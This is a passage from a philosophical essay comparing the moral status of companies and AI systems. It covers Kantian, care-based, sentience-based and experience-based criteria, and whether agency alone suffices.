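Kant's account is a greater problem for List and Pettit, because companies that reason about what to do seem to have what he calls humanity. It is especially awkward for Hess, whose stricter standard requires a company to treat its own humanity as an end, because Kant would say that the rest of us must then treat it as an end too. Bill Wringe accepts that companies probably qualify on the Kantian account and concludes that the ability to reason isn't enough for moral status. Silver warns that this conclusion makes it harder to explain why humans should have a higher status than other animals. But one could hold that reasoning raises a being's moral status only if that being also has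 experience.

Agnieszka Jaworska bases full moral status on the capacity to care about something. She wanted to explain why young children have this status although they can't yet reason as Kant requires. On her account, caring involves emotions such as joy when things go well for what one cares about and grief when one loses it. Silver suggests that a company's judgements about what is valuable might play the same role as these emotions, since they guide whom it hires and how it invests. This suggestion isn't very persuasive. Jaworska turned to emotion because it doesn't depend on sophisticated judgement, so replacing it with judgement mostly returns us to Kant's account.

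Silver argues that companies may have states that work like pleasure and pain, which would matter if moral status depends on sentience. A company that wins an award for being a good employer might buy champagne for its staff and hang the plaque in the lobby, and one that loses market share might lay people off or start ill-considered projects. The argument that such companies are sentient applies only to people who are functionalists about feelings. List limits his functionalism to beliefs and desires, and Björnsson and Hess say that their own argument doesn't depend on whether guilt also has a felt quality.

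Finally, Silver considers the view that moral status requires experience in Nagel's sense. He finds it hard to imagine that something could plan, reason and care about its values without being conscious, and he suspects that companies seem unconscious mainly because they are built so differently from us. He thinks we shouldn't simply assume that companies feel nothing, because if we were mistaken, we would be wronging a whole class of beings.

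We should take such mistakes seriously, but caution can also harm people. Giving a company consideration for its own sake matters only if this sometimes outweighs what would be better for people. In Leffler's wage dispute, for example, it would count against giving the workers their raise. Accepting this would be reasonable if there were good evidence of corporate experience, but the evidence is weak. Silver's argument does show that nobody should move directly from "a company is an agent" to "we owe it nothing". That step needs a further premise about experience, which List and Pettit assumed in their book without defending it.

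Silver expects few practical changes even if he is right. Companies don't seem to value living for its own sake, since they often accept takeovers that will break them up if the price is high enough, and the law already protects the things they do value. He leaves open whether companies should vote, and adds that our rights would still limit theirs. This makes his conclusion easier to accept, but also brings his view closer to Leffler's claim that companies are merely notable.

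### From corporations to AI systems

In his 2021 article on group agency and artificial intelligence, List argues that AI systems raise many of the same moral questions as companies. Both are nonhuman agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives, and when either causes harm, it may be impossible to trace the harm to a person sufficiently at fault. If a self-driving car injures someone, the engineers may have been careful and the passenger asleep. List tentatively concludes that AI systems, like companies, could under certain conditions be responsible moral agents with limited rights and legal personhood. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if their designers have made them capable of moral agency, or if some person or organization has agreed to accept liability.

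He treats AI systems and companies alike on moral status as well. Without experience, they have at most the limited rights that are useful to people. If an AI system ever became conscious, there might be a case for a stronger status, but in 2021 he considered this very hypothetical.

Lawyers had compared companies and machines before. Gabriel Hallevy's 2013 book *When Robots Kill* proposes applying criminal law to AI, partly on the model of corporate crime. Peter Asaro reversed Thurlow's complaint in the title of a chapter on robots, "A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn", and called for further work on how useful the analogy is. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) take up that task. They concentrate on moral responsibility because they think legal precedent makes it hardly worth asking whether the law can hold nonhuman agents responsible.

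An AI system's lack of consciousness wouldn't by itself rule out legal personality, since companies are legal persons whether or not they are conscious. But legislators gave companies legal personality because it was useful, not because companies deserved it. A company can own property, so a court can make it pay for the harm it causes. An AI system usually owns nothing, and if its developer could make it legally liable for its own mistakes, the developer might escape paying for them. Whether to give AI systems legal personality therefore depends mostly on how it would affect people, and the answer could differ from the one for companies.

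In a 2024 report on AI welfare, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues took seriously the possibility that a sufficiently sophisticated agent deserves moral consideration even if it isn't conscious. An AI system that set its own goals and reflected on its values might then deserve moral consideration even if nothing felt good or bad to it. Semler takes no position on this, but she observes that philosophers traditionally regard all moral agents as moral patients, and that unconscious moral agents would be an exception if being a patient requires consciousness.

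### If agency alone is enough

If agency is enough for moral status, companies have moral status too, because they plan for decades, revise their commitments and act on their values. Anyone who finds this absurd has to add a further condition. To maintain that an AI system that feels nothing can have moral status, they need a condition that excludes companies but admits such a system.

One candidate condition is that an agent's goals must be its own. A company's goals may belong to the shareholders who set it up to make money. Developers likewise train AI systems to be useful, and most of these systems have much less power than companies to change their purpose, so the condition is more likely to exclude an AI system than a company.

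Unity is a slightly better criterion. An organization as divided as Intel was in the early 1980s may have no single set of interests to respect. An AI system could be more consistent, but many copies of it may run at once on different tasks with no information about each other, and it would be hard to say which copy, or which combination of copies, has the interests. A small firm with a careful board might well be more unified than such a system.

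We could also require that an agent care about its own survival to have moral status, which might exclude companies, since they often agree to break themselves up. However, some companies fight takeovers, and a developer could train an AI system to be indifferent to being switched off. The system's moral status would then depend on its developer's choice, perhaps made for commercial reasons. Also, a person who would gladly die for a cause still has moral claims on us.

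The most promising condition is that the agent must not have members whose interests we already take into account. When a company goes bankrupt, we consider its workers, lenders and customers, and counting the company as well may seem to count the same losses twice. An AI system has no members, so the condition treats it differently from a company. But the condition also implies that we owed the automated firm nothing for its own sake while it had thirty human employees, and that it acquired moral status when its owners replaced the last of them with software. This is hard to believe, because the firm pursued the same goals in the same way before and after.

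The worry about counting twice also doesn't exclude companies completely. In the factory example, the board could be committed to a plan that no director wanted. If satisfying an agent's desires matters even when nobody feels anything, the company's desire should count in addition to the directors' desires, because it is different from them.

Someone could instead accept that companies have moral status but give them very little weight. If a company counted for a thousandth as much as a person, an owner could set up 10,000 automated firms, each with programs that keep its commitments consistent, and their claims would together equal those of ten people. The same problem arises for AI systems that are easy to copy. Reducing the weight further would not solve it, because any fixed weight above zero allows someone to create enough such agents to outweigh a human being.

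Experience is a much simpler condition for moral status. It excludes any company or AI system that feels nothing, however capable it is. Agency can still affect what we owe to conscious beings. For example, we shouldn't interfere with an adult's reasonable plans, but a mouse has no such plans to respect. The drawback of requiring experience is that moral status depends on something we don't know how to detect reliably in companies or machines.

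A company facing closure can ask, through its lawyers, to finish a project that matters to its plans. An AI system that felt nothing could make the same request about a project it had worked on for ten years and that mattered just as much to its plans. Some people will still feel that the AI system would have a claim on us. But if we would refuse the company without thinking we had wronged it, we need a reason other than agency to treat the AI system differently.
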